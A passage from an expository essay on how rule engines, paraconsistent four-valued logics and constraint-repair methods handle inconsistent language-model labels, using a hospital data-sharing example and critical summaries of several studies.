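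| Defeasible, $I \Rightarrow P$ | as a defeasible rule for $\neg P$, equally strong | no, and not $\neg P$ either | permitted |
| Strict, $I \rightarrow P$ | as the fact $\neg P$ | yes, and $\neg P$ too | forbidden |
| Defeasible, $I \Rightarrow P$ | not at all; a "no" adds no fact | yes | forbidden |

In the first version, a fact beats a defeasible rule, so the constraint has no effect. The second version treats the label as evidence that other evidence can defeat. The evidence ties, so the engine proves neither side. Since n1 needs a proof of $P$, it does not apply, and n2 permits sharing.

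The third version produces an outright contradiction. *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming* explains that the logic can prove a statement and its negation only if its strict part proves both, as it does here. The engine still needs a rule for every further conclusion, so the contradiction can't oblige the hospital to send the message to a newspaper.

Whether the hospital may share the message therefore depends on which arrow the designer chooses, or on the convention for storing "no". The designer could also rank the constraint above the label, but that overrides the model's answer about personal data, which is close to repairing the labels. The engine will carry out any of these choices correctly, but none of them follows from the hospital's two norms.

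### Storing the first answer

The simplest way to keep a verdict from changing from one day to the next is to ask the model once and store the answer. At least one soundness proof for reasoning with language-model labels assumes that the system does this. Storing the answer also helps the hospital, because staff can rely on a verdict and an appeal concerns the same label as the original decision.

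Storing a label doesn't make it less arbitrary. If the system draws its answers at random, storage means it draws once instead of every time, so the odds of each verdict stay the same and the hospital keeps using the first answer. If one department's wording gets "no" and another's gets "yes", the verdict depends on which department asked first. Storing answers under the exact text of the question instead would let the two departments keep opposite answers about the same message.

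Storing labels also does not ensure that similar cases get the same label. The model labels a second message separately, even if it differs from the first only in the patient's name. If the provider updates the model without notice, as Simpson and colleagues observed, old messages keep the old model's labels while new ones get the new model's. Storage does not resolve conflicts between incompatible labels either.

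It makes more sense to store rules, as Simpson and colleagues propose. A norm base might have a few hundred rules and a million cases, so experts can read every rule but not every label. They must still read the rules, because language models are also inconsistent when they draft rules. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had language models translate an Australian consumer code into this logic. The output varied even when they fixed the random seed and set the temperature to zero.

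Rewording affects translation as well. In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026), models translated theorems into the language of a proof checker. Changing "if $|G|=132$ then $G$ is not simple" to "$|G|=132$ implies $G$ is not simple" was enough to spoil a correct translation. But when the translations of the original and reworded versions both compiled, they were nearly always almost identical, so in mathematics the compiler catches many of these errors. Translations of legal rules may fail less visibly, as most of GPT-4's did for Wiles.

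Correct translation matters most where exceptions decide the case. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) represents statutes as trees of rules, exceptions and counter-exceptions. The trees helped most when an exception decided the outcome, but errors in reading the statute limited the benefit in practice.

### What the model has already inferred

The rule-engine view assumes that the model supplies facts and the engine draws inferences from them. But the model may already make many inferences when it judges whether a message contains personal data.

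Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, compared the two kinds of inference on real non-disclosure agreements. The task was to decide whether a clause entails a claim, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They relabelled 400 examples from an existing dataset by strict logic, under which a clause entails a claim only if the clause can't be true while the claim is false. This moved 71 examples from "entailed" to "neutral". In one of their examples, a clause allows the recipient to use information solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed. It doesn't strictly follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state that purpose.

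Five models then answered directly. They also translated each clause and claim into logic for the Z3 solver. The error columns give percentages of all examples.

| Model | Accuracy: alone / with Z3 | Neutral called entailed: alone / with Z3 | Entailed called neutral: alone / with Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% / 74.5% | 20.3% / 3.9% | 2.5% / 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% / 45.3% | 12.1% / 1.1% | 9.8% / 21.5% |
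| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% / 60.3% | 17.4% / 8.2% | 6.5% / 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% / 48.3% | 25.9% / 12.6% | 1.3% / 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% / 42.1% | 30.4% / 11.3% | 4.2% / 27.3% |

All five models inferred more from the clauses than the solver did, and all five missed more claims that actually followed when they used the solver. Only Claude was more accurate with it, partly because the other models often wrote bad solver code. After three rounds of corrections, 28.7% of Llama's code was still unusable. The table shows that a solver can't supply an unwritten assumption, but it isn't evidence that solvers reason badly.

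Models aren't necessarily wrong to read more into a text than it states. Lawyers do it too, and the study's two annotators disagreed on 19% of the labels, mostly about whether a claim was entailed or neutral. But this is a problem for a norm base because the assumption isn't recorded. If the model answers "yes" on personal data because it assumes that a room number is enough to identify a patient, the log contains only the "yes". The engine may have another rule about room numbers that would have led to the opposite conclusion.

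A designer also can't get an engine's reliability by telling the model to act as one. Wang and colleagues prompted models to classify each claim by running the solver on their translations. The models sometimes gave a definite result that the solver didn't return when the researchers ran it. This happened least with GPT-OSS (15.3% of cases) and most with Qwen (52.5%). Excluding invalid translations lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

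One remedy is to make the model show its evidence. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) splits the checking of medical bills between ordinary code and a language model. The code checks quantity limits and excluded combinations, while the model judges whether the clinical notes support each billed item. The model has to quote a passage word for word, and if the quotation isn't in the notes, the system does not count the item as supported.

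They tested four open-weight models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, once each on 36 invented cases. With two models, the split system got more cases right than giving the model the whole task did (22 versus 19, and 33 versus 32). With the other two, it got fewer right (28 versus 35, and 28 versus 32). For the weakest model, it cut the number of bills wrongly accepted from 14 to 5. Sometimes the quotation check rejected a correct judgment because the model hadn't quoted properly. The differences are rough because there were so few cases, but traceable verdicts clearly weren't always more accurate.

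Quotations would help the hospital with only one of its two norms. The model can support the label "contains personal data" by quoting a name or a date of birth. But the permission to share depends on the message being anonymous, and quoting one passage can't show that the rest of the message doesn't identify anyone.

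## The view that contradictions should be kept and contained

A rule engine requires one label for each predicate, so when the evidence about a message conflicts, the designer has to choose one before the engine can run. Some logicians would rather record both labels. The contradiction is then visible in the norm base, and the designer chooses a logic in which a contradiction about one message doesn't affect unrelated conclusions.

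Keeping contradictions is attractive because a conflict between labels is informative. If the model labels a message as both containing and not containing personal data, the hospital would probably like to know, and a single "yes" or "no" would hide the conflict.

### Four values instead of two

In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap considered a computer that answers questions using statements people have entered. People make mistakes, so two statements will eventually contradict each other. For each statement, Belnap's computer records separately whether any source has affirmed it and whether any source has denied it.

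| Affirmed? | Denied? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| yes | yes | both (a glut) |
| no | no | neither (a gap) |

The values describe the computer's information, not the world. A message can't both contain personal data and contain none, but two sources can disagree about whether it does.

If $u$ is 1 when a statement has support and $v$ is 1 when its denial has support, each value is a pair $\langle u,v\rangle$. Negation swaps the two numbers, and "and" and "or" work on each number separately:

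$$\neg\langle u,v\rangle = \langle v,u\rangle$$
$$\langle u_1,v_1\rangle \wedge \langle u_2,v_2\rangle = \langle \min(u_1,u_2),\max(v_1,v_2)\rangle$$
$$\langle u_1,v_1\rangle \vee \langle u_2,v_2\rangle = \langle \max(u_1,u_2),\min(v_1,v_2)\rangle$$

A conclusion follows if it has support ($u=1$) whenever all the premises do.

This definition blocks explosion. Suppose $P$ is a glut, with value $\langle 1,1\rangle$. Let $Q$ be the claim that the hospital must send the message to a newspaper, which is plainly false and has value $\langle 0,1\rangle$. Then "$P$ or $Q$" and not-$P$ both have value $\langle 1,1\rangle$, so both have support, but $Q$ has none. The classical step from those two statements to $Q$ fails because in this logic not-$P$ doesn't rule out $P$.

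Many logics block explosion, and logicians call them paraconsistent. *Efficient Decision Procedures for RNmatrix Semantics* (2026) covers Newton da Costa's hierarchy of such logics, in which each weaker logic tolerates deeper contradictions than the one before. In practice, hardly anyone wants a contradiction to imply everything. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a reasoning benchmark for language models, counts abstaining as the correct response to contradictory premises.

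But the step that fails is also useful in ordinary reasoning, and the hospital's constraints depend on it. The original labels were $I$ yes (identifies a patient), $P$ no (personal data) and $A$ yes (anonymous). With only two values, no label for $P$ satisfies both constraints. If $P$ is a glut, both $I \rightarrow P$ (read as "not $I$, or $P$") and $\neg(P \wedge A)$ are $\langle 1,1\rangle$, so both have support. Classically they imply that a message can't both identify a patient and be anonymous, but here that consequence is $\langle 0,1\rangle$, plainly false. The logic contains the contradiction partly by blocking the inference that would have exposed a wrong label for $I$ or $A$.

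A designer can restore part of the inference by treating each constraint as a rule that adds support for its conclusion. A rule that personal data is never anonymous would then add support against $A$, making $A$ a glut too. So a contained contradiction can still spread through the declared rules, though it won't affect the newspaper.

Four values are also coarse, since they treat weak and strong evidence the same. *Decoupling Evidence Sources in Paraconsistent Logic* (2026) uses a logic in which support for a claim and support against it each range from 0 to 1, with Belnap's values at the corners of a square. *Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026) criticizes the use of four values with language models on similar grounds and proposes adding a third number for indeterminacy. A hospital deciding whether to send a message would still need cut-offs for these numbers.

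### Asking a model to verify and then to refute

Allen and four colleagues (extended version, 2026) fill in Belnap's two records by asking a language model two questions. Their program first puts a basic statement into words. In one prompt, the model judges whether the statement is correct and must end with "verified" or "cannot verify". In a separate prompt, it judges whether the statement can be refuted and must end with "refuted" or "cannot refute". The program runs each prompt three times and takes the majority answer.

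The model refutes "penguins fly" and can't verify it, so the value is false. It can neither verify nor refute the claim that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, because the answer depends on who counts as the discoverer. The value is therefore a gap, neither true nor false, whereas a single true-or-false question would have forced the model to choose one.

The program also allows a third outcome for each question, a reply in neither format or no reply at all, which makes nine pairs possible. The third outcome never occurred in 14,400 evaluations, so in practice the method used only Belnap's four values.

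The program then stores the pair permanently, and a theorem prover looks it up whenever a proof requires that statement's value. The prover uses a paraconsistent logic. Thomas Ferguson, one of the five researchers, had already proved that a proof method for this logic is sound (it proves only what follows from the premises) and complete (it proves everything that follows from them).

The main theoretical result is that Ferguson's logic remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the values. The logic allows any assignment of pairs to basic statements. The model's stored answers are one such assignment, so whatever holds for all assignments holds for them, which gives soundness. Conversely, someone could load any assignment into the store before the model answers anything. The assignments possible with a model are therefore the same as those the logic already allowed, so completeness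 also holds.

This argument doesn't depend on how language models work. It would still hold if the program tossed two coins for each statement and stored the results.

### How often the models gave both answers

In May 2025, Allen and colleagues tested how good the stored values are, using 400 items from GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short general-knowledge questions. Each item paired a question with a proposed answer, and half the answers were wrong. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model from each family, all since surpassed by newer models. For comparison, the same models also answered a single true-or-false question about each item.

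Asking two questions instead of one raised the average macro-F1 by 0.062. This score averages how well a method identifies true items and how well it identifies false ones, with a maximum of 1. But it covered only the items the method judged plainly true or plainly false. Coverage, the share of such items, was 0.456 lower than with a single question, so the two-question method gave no usable answer on almost half the items. It also used about twice as much text and took nearly three times as long.

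The comparison is uneven because only one of the two methods could skip items. A fairer test would let the single-question method skip its least certain items too. Still, the skipped items seem to have been hard. If macro-F1 is roughly the share of correct answers, and the two methods did equally well on the items both answered, then the single-question method got only 51% to 55% of the skipped items right. That is barely better than guessing, so a glut or gap looks like a useful warning.

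Asking two questions instead of one didn't help every model. On GPQA, GPT-4o mini scored lower with two questions under all three prompt styles, even though it skipped 31% to 56% of the items. Under one of these styles, it verified only 2% of the items without also refuting them, although half were correct.

Gluts were more common than gaps, and the families seemed to differ a lot. On SimpleQA, the GPT models produced gluts on 59.0% of items, the Llama models on 52.9% and the Claude models on 19.6%. Allen and colleagues take gluts to be real contradictions in what a model knows, which no change in how the statement is worded could resolve. But these rates all come from a long style of prompt that tells the model to work through the question in steps. Averaging the two models in each family gives very different rates for the short prompts:

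| Family | SimpleQA, short | SimpleQA, long | GPQA, short | GPQA, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 10% | 59% | 13% | 53% |
| Llama | 11% | 53% | 6% | 45% |
| Claude | 4% | 20% | 16% | 48% |

The items are the same within each benchmark, so the style of prompt accounts for most of the gluts. Under the long refutation prompt, the model must give "an affirmative case for why the answer is incorrect", while under the long verification prompt, its stated goal isn't to find fault. A model that follows both instructions will often find something to say on each side. Claude's low glut rate on SimpleQA doesn't carry over to GPQA, so it isn't a fixed trait of the Claude family.

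A glut may therefore show only that the answer depends on how someone asked, but that is still worth knowing. In the earlier example, the labels of 200 messages depended on which of two questions the designer chose. If the model answered "yes" to both questions for those messages, marking them as gluts would make that dependence visible.

### The medication rules

To demonstrate the whole system, Allen and colleagues built a knowledge base about drug safety, with 28 general rules and 200 facts about particular drugs. They deliberately included some false rules, such as that benzodiazepines are not addictive and that anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen are safe for the heart. The reasoner applied the rules to the facts and derived 712 new statements, and GPT-4o tried to both verify and refute each one.

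The run produced 92 gluts and two gaps. The largest group of gluts, 25, came from the conclusion that particular opioids are not addictive, and another 11 came from the conclusion that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. One of the gaps was on whether aspirin is safe for the heart, which is a fair response because low doses protect some patients and cause bleeding in others. The run took about 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model.

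These gluts differ from the ones in the benchmark results. GPT-4o refuted the claim that Valium isn't addictive and couldn't verify it, so its own labels were consistent, and the contradiction was between its answer and the false rule. The example shows a language model catching mistakes in a rule base, which could be useful to people who write norms, but it doesn't show how to reason with a model whose own labels conflict. Allen and colleagues also count the errors that the model caught, but not those it missed.

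They stress that the knowledge base stayed satisfiable despite the 92 gluts, meaning that some assignment of values supports everything in it. This logic guarantees that, because if every basic statement is a glut, then so is every statement built from them, and every assertion in the base has support.

They also contrast their reasoner with a classical one, which would derive every conclusion from a contradiction. But defeasible deontic logic doesn't do that either. They leave for future work a direct comparison with classical reasoning over the same labels, including how often classical reasoning would collapse or need repairs.

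### What the proof leaves open

The soundness proof assumes that the program stores its answers and that it words each statement faithfully. The first assumption is easy to satisfy.

Wording instability undermines the second. The program gives each formula a single wording, but "the message contains personal data" and "the message is not free of personal data" both express the same formula faithfully. If the model responds differently to them, the hospital could end up with either of two sets of stored values, depending on which wording the program uses. The theorem applies to both sets and gives no reason to prefer one.

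In the medication example, the program passed the model bare formulas such as "Nonaddictive(valium)" and relied on the names to convey the meaning. Allen and colleagues therefore advise designers to write "ibuprofen" instead of "drug_0042" and "CausesLiverDamage" instead of "hepTox". They warn that the model may return a gap for a formula like "Monitored(warfarin)" even if the model contains information about how doctors use warfarin. Renaming a predicate throughout a rule base can thus change the facts and, through them, the verdicts, whereas in ordinary logic it never changes what follows from the rule base. Allen and colleagues haven't yet compared different ways of wording the same formula.

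The hospital has a further problem, because the model's training data covered Valium but not message 17. "ContainsPersonalData(message_17)" would presumably be a gap every time unless the program put the message's text in the prompt. Allen and colleagues suggest retrieving documents for the prompt, and their proof would still apply. But their experiments tested general knowledge, so the error rates are only a rough guide to judgments about a document.

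The reasoner doesn't give special treatment to errors that produce no contradiction, either. If the model verifies a false statement and fails to refute it, the reasoner treats it as a fact, and every conclusion drawn from it inherits the error. Allen and colleagues accept this and point out that any knowledge base with false entries has the same problem. But the problem isn't small here, because perhaps a quarter to two fifths of the plain labels were wrong, judging by the average macro-F1 of between 0.61 and 0.74 on items with a plain answer.

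### MONIR and contested norms

The medication rules contain no obligations or permissions, but Yang, Wu and Ji (2026) apply Belnap's values to norms in *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning*. They designed their format, MONIR, for checking a product against a technical standard before final testing, when documents, simulations and expert notes may disagree. A language model can help turn the standard into rules, but a logic program evaluates them. Yang, Wu and Ji prove several properties of the format but report no experiments.

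MONIR stores support for and against each fact. Norms have no truth values in it. A norm produces an output, such as "sharing is forbidden", and also has a state that depends on the support for its condition:

| Support for the condition | State of the norm | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none either way | pending | none |
| only against | out | none |
| only for | applicable | yes, unless exempted |
| for and against | contested | yes, unless exempted |

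A contested norm therefore has the same effect as an applicable one. Any support for a norm's condition triggers the norm, and support against the condition stays on record but does not stop the norm from taking effect.

MONIR handles compliance in the same way. Suppose the hospital must encrypt every message, but one log records a message as encrypted and another records it as unencrypted. The duty is then both fulfilled and violated. A separate reporting policy turns such states into verdicts. The reference policy that Yang and colleagues supply can return several verdicts at once, and here it returns "noncompliant" and "conflicted". Evidence of a violation is enough for "noncompliant", even if there is also evidence of fulfilment.

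A conclusion drawn from contested evidence isn't always marked as contested. In MONIR the state of one norm can be the condition of another, as in "if the hospital has violated the duty to encrypt, it must notify the patient". Such a condition can have support for it but never against it. The duty to notify is therefore "applicable" instead of "contested", even though one of the logs shows that the hospital did encrypt the message. The overall verdict still includes "conflicted", but the state of the duty to notify doesn't indicate that the breach is in doubt. The robot arm in the experiment by Waldner and colleagues incurred duties to repair breaches that never happened, and the hospital could likewise incur a duty to notify the patient when there was no breach.

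Rules about facts also need care. A MONIR rule from "identifies a patient" to "contains personal data" passes on support both for and against. If the model answers that a message doesn't identify a patient, the rule adds support against personal data, even though the message might name a nurse. The rule is therefore stronger than the hospital's constraint $I \rightarrow P$, which doesn't imply anything about whether a message that doesn't identify a patient contains personal data. A designer can avoid this with a more complicated condition, but has to notice the problem first.

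### The hospital's message under three reporting policies

For the hospital's message, the model's "yes" on $I$ supports $P$ through the rule, and its "no" on $P$ counts against it, so $P$ is a glut. Norm n1, which forbids sharing personal data, is contested but still produces its prohibition.

MONIR has no ranking of norms, so the designer has to write the priority of n1 over n2 as an exemption under which n2 doesn't apply if the message contains personal data. This exemption also depends on $P$, so it too is contested and takes effect. Norm n2 therefore produces no permission, even though the model labelled the message anonymous.

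If nobody has yet recorded whether the hospital shared the message, the reference policy returns "undetermined" and "conflicted". If the hospital shares it, the verdict becomes "noncompliant" and "conflicted". These labels are a good description of the situation, but the hospital still has to send the message or withhold it, and for that it needs a policy on contested prohibitions. MONIR lets the designer write one, and these are three reasonable candidates:

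| Policy | Result for this message |
|---|---|
| A prohibition counts even if it is contested | The hospital may not share it |
| A prohibition counts only if it is uncontested, and anything else is allowed | The hospital may share it |
| A member of staff decides whenever a norm is contested | It depends on what that person finds |

The labels, the constraint and the norms are the same in every row, so the reporting policy alone determines the outcome. In the rule engine, the choice of arrow for the constraint had much the same effect. The decision is better made in a reporting policy, because the policy is written down once, covers every contested norm, and can be sent to the hospital's privacy officer for approval. This partly answers the complaint that whoever happens to write the prompt decides the cases.

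For the decision, though, the first policy treats a glut as a "yes" and the second as a "no". Both reduce four values to two and keep the extra information only as a note in the log. The four values affect what happens to the message only under the third policy, where a person reads it.

The amount of reading depends on the glut rate. At the rates in the benchmark results, staff would have to read between 40 and 160 of every 1,000 messages with the short prompts, and between 200 and 590 with the long ones. The benchmark used quiz questions rather than messages, so the real numbers could be quite different. The wording of the prompts would still have a large effect on the staff's workload, and a hospital under pressure could reduce it by choosing prompts that produce fewer gluts, even if the labels were no better.

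MONIR offers more help with gaps. A designer can check whether the verdict would be "compliant" however the missing facts turned out, and if so, nobody needs to look them up. This check is hard to compute in the worst case (coNP-complete), while evaluating a fixed set of evidence is fast. The check fills in only facts that have no support either way, so it can't settle a glut.

MONIR also doesn't remove support once it has been added during a run. If a staff member reads the message and finds a patient's name in it, someone has to delete the model's "no" from the evidence and run the evaluation again. Allen and colleagues regard a glut as a legitimate state of the record, not an error that needs repair. That makes sense for a database that records what its sources claim. But the hospital's message either contains personal data or doesn't, so one of the two records about it is wrong.

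## The view that answers should be repaired before the rules apply

The hospital's designer could also try to find the wrong label and correct it before any norm applies. Three yes/no labels allow eight combinations, and the hospital's two constraints rule out four of them, including the model's answer that the message identifies a patient, contains no personal data and is anonymous. The designer therefore knows, without reading the message, that at least one of those labels is wrong. The model's confidence in each label gives some indication of which to change.

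The labels for $I$ and $A$ are also evidence about $P$, and the constraints specify how that evidence bears on it. A designer who only records the contradiction does not use this evidence.

### BeliefBank and ConCoRD

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, applied this idea to Macaw, a question-answering model. They asked it true/false questions about 85 animals and plants, stored the answers, and specified 2,612 constraints, such as that dogs have tails and that nothing is both a bird and a fish. Each answer and constraint had a weight. They then used a weighted MaxSAT solver to find the truth values that minimized the total weight of the answers and constraints violated.

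Macaw had answered, for example, that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, which violates a constraint. Rejecting "a pine is a plant" would have violated further constraints, because Macaw had also answered that a pine is a tree. Rejecting "a pine is a vertebrate" avoided those violations and corrected the error.

Repair raised the F1 score from 69.3 to 85.8. This score penalizes both accepting false statements and rejecting true ones. The share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfied rose from 72.5% to 96.0%, which is unsurprising because the solver was minimizing violations of those constraints. The gain in accuracy matters more, but the test favoured the method because Kassner and colleagues annotated only some of the facts by hand and used the constraints to derive the correct answers for others. An answer that fitted the constraints was therefore more likely to count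 as correct.

Macaw's errors also suited the method, because most were wrong "yes" answers, which constraints that stop two categories from overlapping are good at catching. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. It accepted, for example, that a poodle is a bathroom. A wrong "no" is harder to catch. A model that answered "no" to all three of the hospital's questions would satisfy both constraints. Kassner and colleagues kept the solver from rejecting everything by adding weaker constraints in the reverse direction, such as that anything with a tail is a dog, a cat or another listed animal with a tail.

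Gathering constraints by hand is slow. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConCoRD, a system that estimates the constraints with a second model trained to predict whether one answer entails or contradicts another. On the BeliefBank facts, ConCoRD raised F1 from 0.831 to 0.914 for the smaller of two Macaw models. The same solver reached 0.862 with the hand-gathered constraints.

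That result doesn't carry over easily to norms. "Dogs have tails" has exceptions, so a cautious estimate can work better than strict adherence. But "Whatever identifies a patient contains personal data" is part of what the hospital's terms mean, and a hospital probably wouldn't want a second language model to decide whether it holds. For each task, Mitchell and colleagues also had to tune how much to trust the answers relative to the constraints.

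Macaw is an old model, but some much newer ones still give inconsistent answers that would need repair. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was only 60.3% consistent across logical reformulations of the same question. On the same measure, GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% and the reasoning model o4-mini scored 96.9%, so the need for repair varies a lot between models.

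### The cheapest repair for the hospital's message

Before the solver can repair the hospital's labels, the designer has to decide what each change costs. Mitchell and colleagues weight an answer by its odds, $p/(1-p)$, and multiply the odds together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so changing a label to which the model gave probability $q$ costs

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If the probabilities are accurate and the errors independent, the cheapest set of changes produces the most probable labels that satisfy the constraints.

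The model gave "yes" on $I$ a probability of 0.8, "no" on $P$ 0.6 and "yes" on $A$ 0.7, so the penalties for changing these answers are 1.386, 0.405 and 0.847. Because the constraints are definitions, the solver may not violate them, which leaves four of the eight combinations of answers. The last column gives the probability of each once the other four are ruled out.

| Labels after repair | Changed | Cost | Verdict on sharing | Probability |
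|---|---|---|---|---|
| $I$ yes, $P$ yes, $A$ no | $P$, $A$ | 1.252 | forbidden | 40% |
| $I$ no, $P$ no, $A$ yes | $I$ | 1.386 | permitted | 35% |
| $I$ no, $P$ no, $A$ no | $I$, $A$ | 2.233 | neither norm applies | 15% |
| $I$ no, $P$ yes, $A$ no | all three | 2.638 | forbidden | 10% |

The repair with the lowest total penalty changes $P$ and $A$, with a penalty of $0.405 + 0.847 = 1.252$. The message then counts as containing personal data, n1 applies, and the hospital may not share it.

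If the model gives "anonymous" a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.70, the penalty for changing that label rises to 1.099. The total penalty for changing $P$ and $A$ is then 1.504. Changing $I$ alone now has a lower penalty, so the hospital may share the message. The verdict switches when the probability passes about 0.727, less than three percentage points above the original figure. Rewording the questions in the insurance study reversed whole labels, so it could plausibly shift a probability by three points.

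The repaired labels also look more certain than they are. The solver picks a combination that forbids sharing because it is the most probable one, but its probability is only 40%. The probabilities of the rows in which $P$ is "yes" add up to exactly 50%. A system that passes only the repaired labels to the rule engine hides how close the decision was. It would be safer to also report the gap between the two most probable combinations and to send near-ties to a member of staff.

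The verdict also depends on the type of weight. Kassner and colleagues used the model's confidence, multiplied by a constant, instead of the log-odds. On that scale, changing $I$ has a weight of 0.8 and changing $P$ and $A$ has a total weight of $0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3$, so the repair with the lowest weight permits sharing. Changing $I$ is also the smaller repair if we count changed labels, since it changes one label instead of two. We therefore have to choose how to measure change before "the smallest change" identifies a repair.

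Log-odds are better justified, but only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the labels given with probability 0.8 are correct. Overconfidence is harmless if it multiplies every log-odds value by the same factor, because the same repair still has the lowest total penalty. It does harm when it is greater for one predicate than another. Changing a confident but wrong label, like GPT-4's on the bathtub full of paint, would carry a large penalty, so the solver would change related labels to fit it.

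### Accepting only what holds in every repair

Database researchers faced the same problem long before language models. *On the Data Complexity of Consistent Query Answering* (2012) explains that an inconsistent database can usually be made consistent in many ways, so cleaning it up forces arbitrary choices. To avoid these choices, Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki proposed in *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases* (1999) that an answer should count as consistent only if it holds in every minimal repair of the database.

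A repair is minimal if no smaller part of its changes would be enough, though another repair may require less total change. The hospital's labels have two minimal repairs: changing $I$ alone, and changing $P$ and $A$ together. The other two repairs in the table aren't minimal because they include the change to $I$, which is enough by itself. The two minimal repairs disagree about all three labels, and one permits sharing while the other forbids it, so no verdict follows.

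Some conclusions can hold in every repair even when no label does. Suppose another norm required staff to log every message that contains personal data or is anonymous. The message is anonymous in one repair and contains personal data in the other, so staff must log it in both. The method also applies the constraints fully, so the message does not both identify a patient and count as anonymous in either repair. By contrast, keeping the contradiction in a four-valued logic blocks the inference that rules out this combination.

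Raising the probability of "anonymous" from 0.70 to 0.75 makes no difference, because the method ignores probabilities. This protects it from bad calibration but makes it very cautious. If the model were 99% confident that the message identifies a patient, changing $I$ would have a cost of 4.595, compared with 1.252 for the alternative, but the method would still give no verdict. A designer could compromise by considering only repairs whose cost is within some margin of the lowest. With a margin of 1, the original message would go to a person, while the message with the 99% label would stay private without human review.

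### Repairing bundles of related answers

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, tested repair on sets of related questions, which are closer to what a norm base needs than facts about animals are. They wrote 390 case files on topics such as scheduling and access control, including 80 on policies and rules, and grouped the questions into bundles of about five. For each question, the model had to decide whether the case file entailed a statement, contradicted it or left it unknown.

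After each answer, the model translates the answer's commitments into logic. An answer of "unknown" adds none. A solver then checks whether the premises and all the answers so far can be true together. If they can't, the solver identifies a set of conflicting answers, and the model has up to two attempts to propose a revision. The program gives priority to revisions that leave earlier answers unchanged. If both attempts fail, the program resets the latest answer to "unknown".

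In one example, a model answers that two meetings may overlap and later that every overlap respects the room's capacity. Each answer is plausible on its own, but the two are incompatible given the case file, so the repair changes the first to "unknown".

The table shows averages over five open models: DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B. A bundle is consistent if the premises and all its answers can be true together.

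| Method | Correct answers | Consistent bundles | Time relative to direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 77% | 52% | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 81% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Majority of 20 reasoned answers | 83% | 59% | 2.65 |
| Solver check only | 79% | 84% | 1.29 |
| Solver check and repair | 82% | 91% | 1.51 |

Repair worked best for DeepSeek-R1, raising the share of consistent bundles from 56% to 94%. Taking the majority of 20 answers was slightly more accurate than repair, but it left about two in five bundles contradictory because it settles each question separately.

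Consistent bundles can still contain wrong answers. If 82% of the answers are correct, at most about 82% of the bundles can be free of errors, so at least 9% of all bundles passed the check despite containing a wrong answer. The true share is probably much higher. If errors were spread independently over five questions, only 37% of the bundles would be entirely correct.

A model could become more consistent simply by answering "unknown" more often, but Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers barely changed. This is hard to reconcile with their check-only method, which replaces a conflicting answer with "unknown". In one comparison, the method made an extra 30% of DeepSeek-R1's bundles consistent. Changing just one answer in each of those bundles would raise the share of "unknown" answers by about six percentage points, but they report a rise of one point. They also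 report DeepSeek-R1's starting accuracy as 80% in one comparison and 68% in another, without explaining the difference. The overall pattern is clear enough, but the exact figures may be unreliable.

When repaired answers feed into a norm base, the preference for earlier answers can let the order of the questions decide the case. Suppose the hospital's program repairs only the newest label. If it starts with $I$, it keeps "identifies a patient" and revises the next two labels to fit, so sharing is forbidden. If it starts with $A$, then moves to $P$ and finally $I$, it keeps "anonymous" and "no personal data" and revises $I$, so sharing is permitted. In the study, allowing earlier answers to be withdrawn as well raised the share of consistent bundles only from 89% to 91%, but for the hospital it could prevent the outcome from depending on question order.

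The hospital also lacks a formal version of the case file, which the solver had in this test. With that, a solver can in principle answer the questions by itself, and Salla and colleagues used solvers this way to check the correct answers. The hospital has only the text of the message and two constraints, so its solver would detect far fewer errors and could rarely identify which label was wrong.

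### Training models to respect constraints or paraphrases

Running a solver adds work every time the system labels a case. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, build the constraints into the model by further training instead. Their training minimizes a quantity called the semantic loss:

$$L = -\ln \sum_{z \,\models\, \alpha} p(z)$$

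Here $\alpha$ is a constraint, $z$ is a combination of labels that satisfies it, and $p(z)$ is the probability the model gives to that combination, treating the labels as independent. The hospital's four permitted combinations have a total probability of 0.24, so the loss is 1.43. The loss would be zero if the model gave no probability to forbidden combinations.

Calanzone and colleagues worked with Llama 2. Its largest version answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. The researchers report that their trained models beat systems with an external solver and, when few facts are available, are more consistent than models given ordinary training on facts. An earlier paper, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), found that the method's advantage over ConCoRD was clearest on facts the model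 hadn't seen in training.

The loss rewards any permitted combination, true or false. For the hospital's message, the loss falls fastest if the model becomes less confident that the message identifies a patient. If the message does identify one, training on the constraints alone could teach the model to miss this. Calanzone and colleagues also supply known facts, which should reduce this risk. But a trained model can still break a constraint on a new case, so a hospital would want to keep checking the model's labels.

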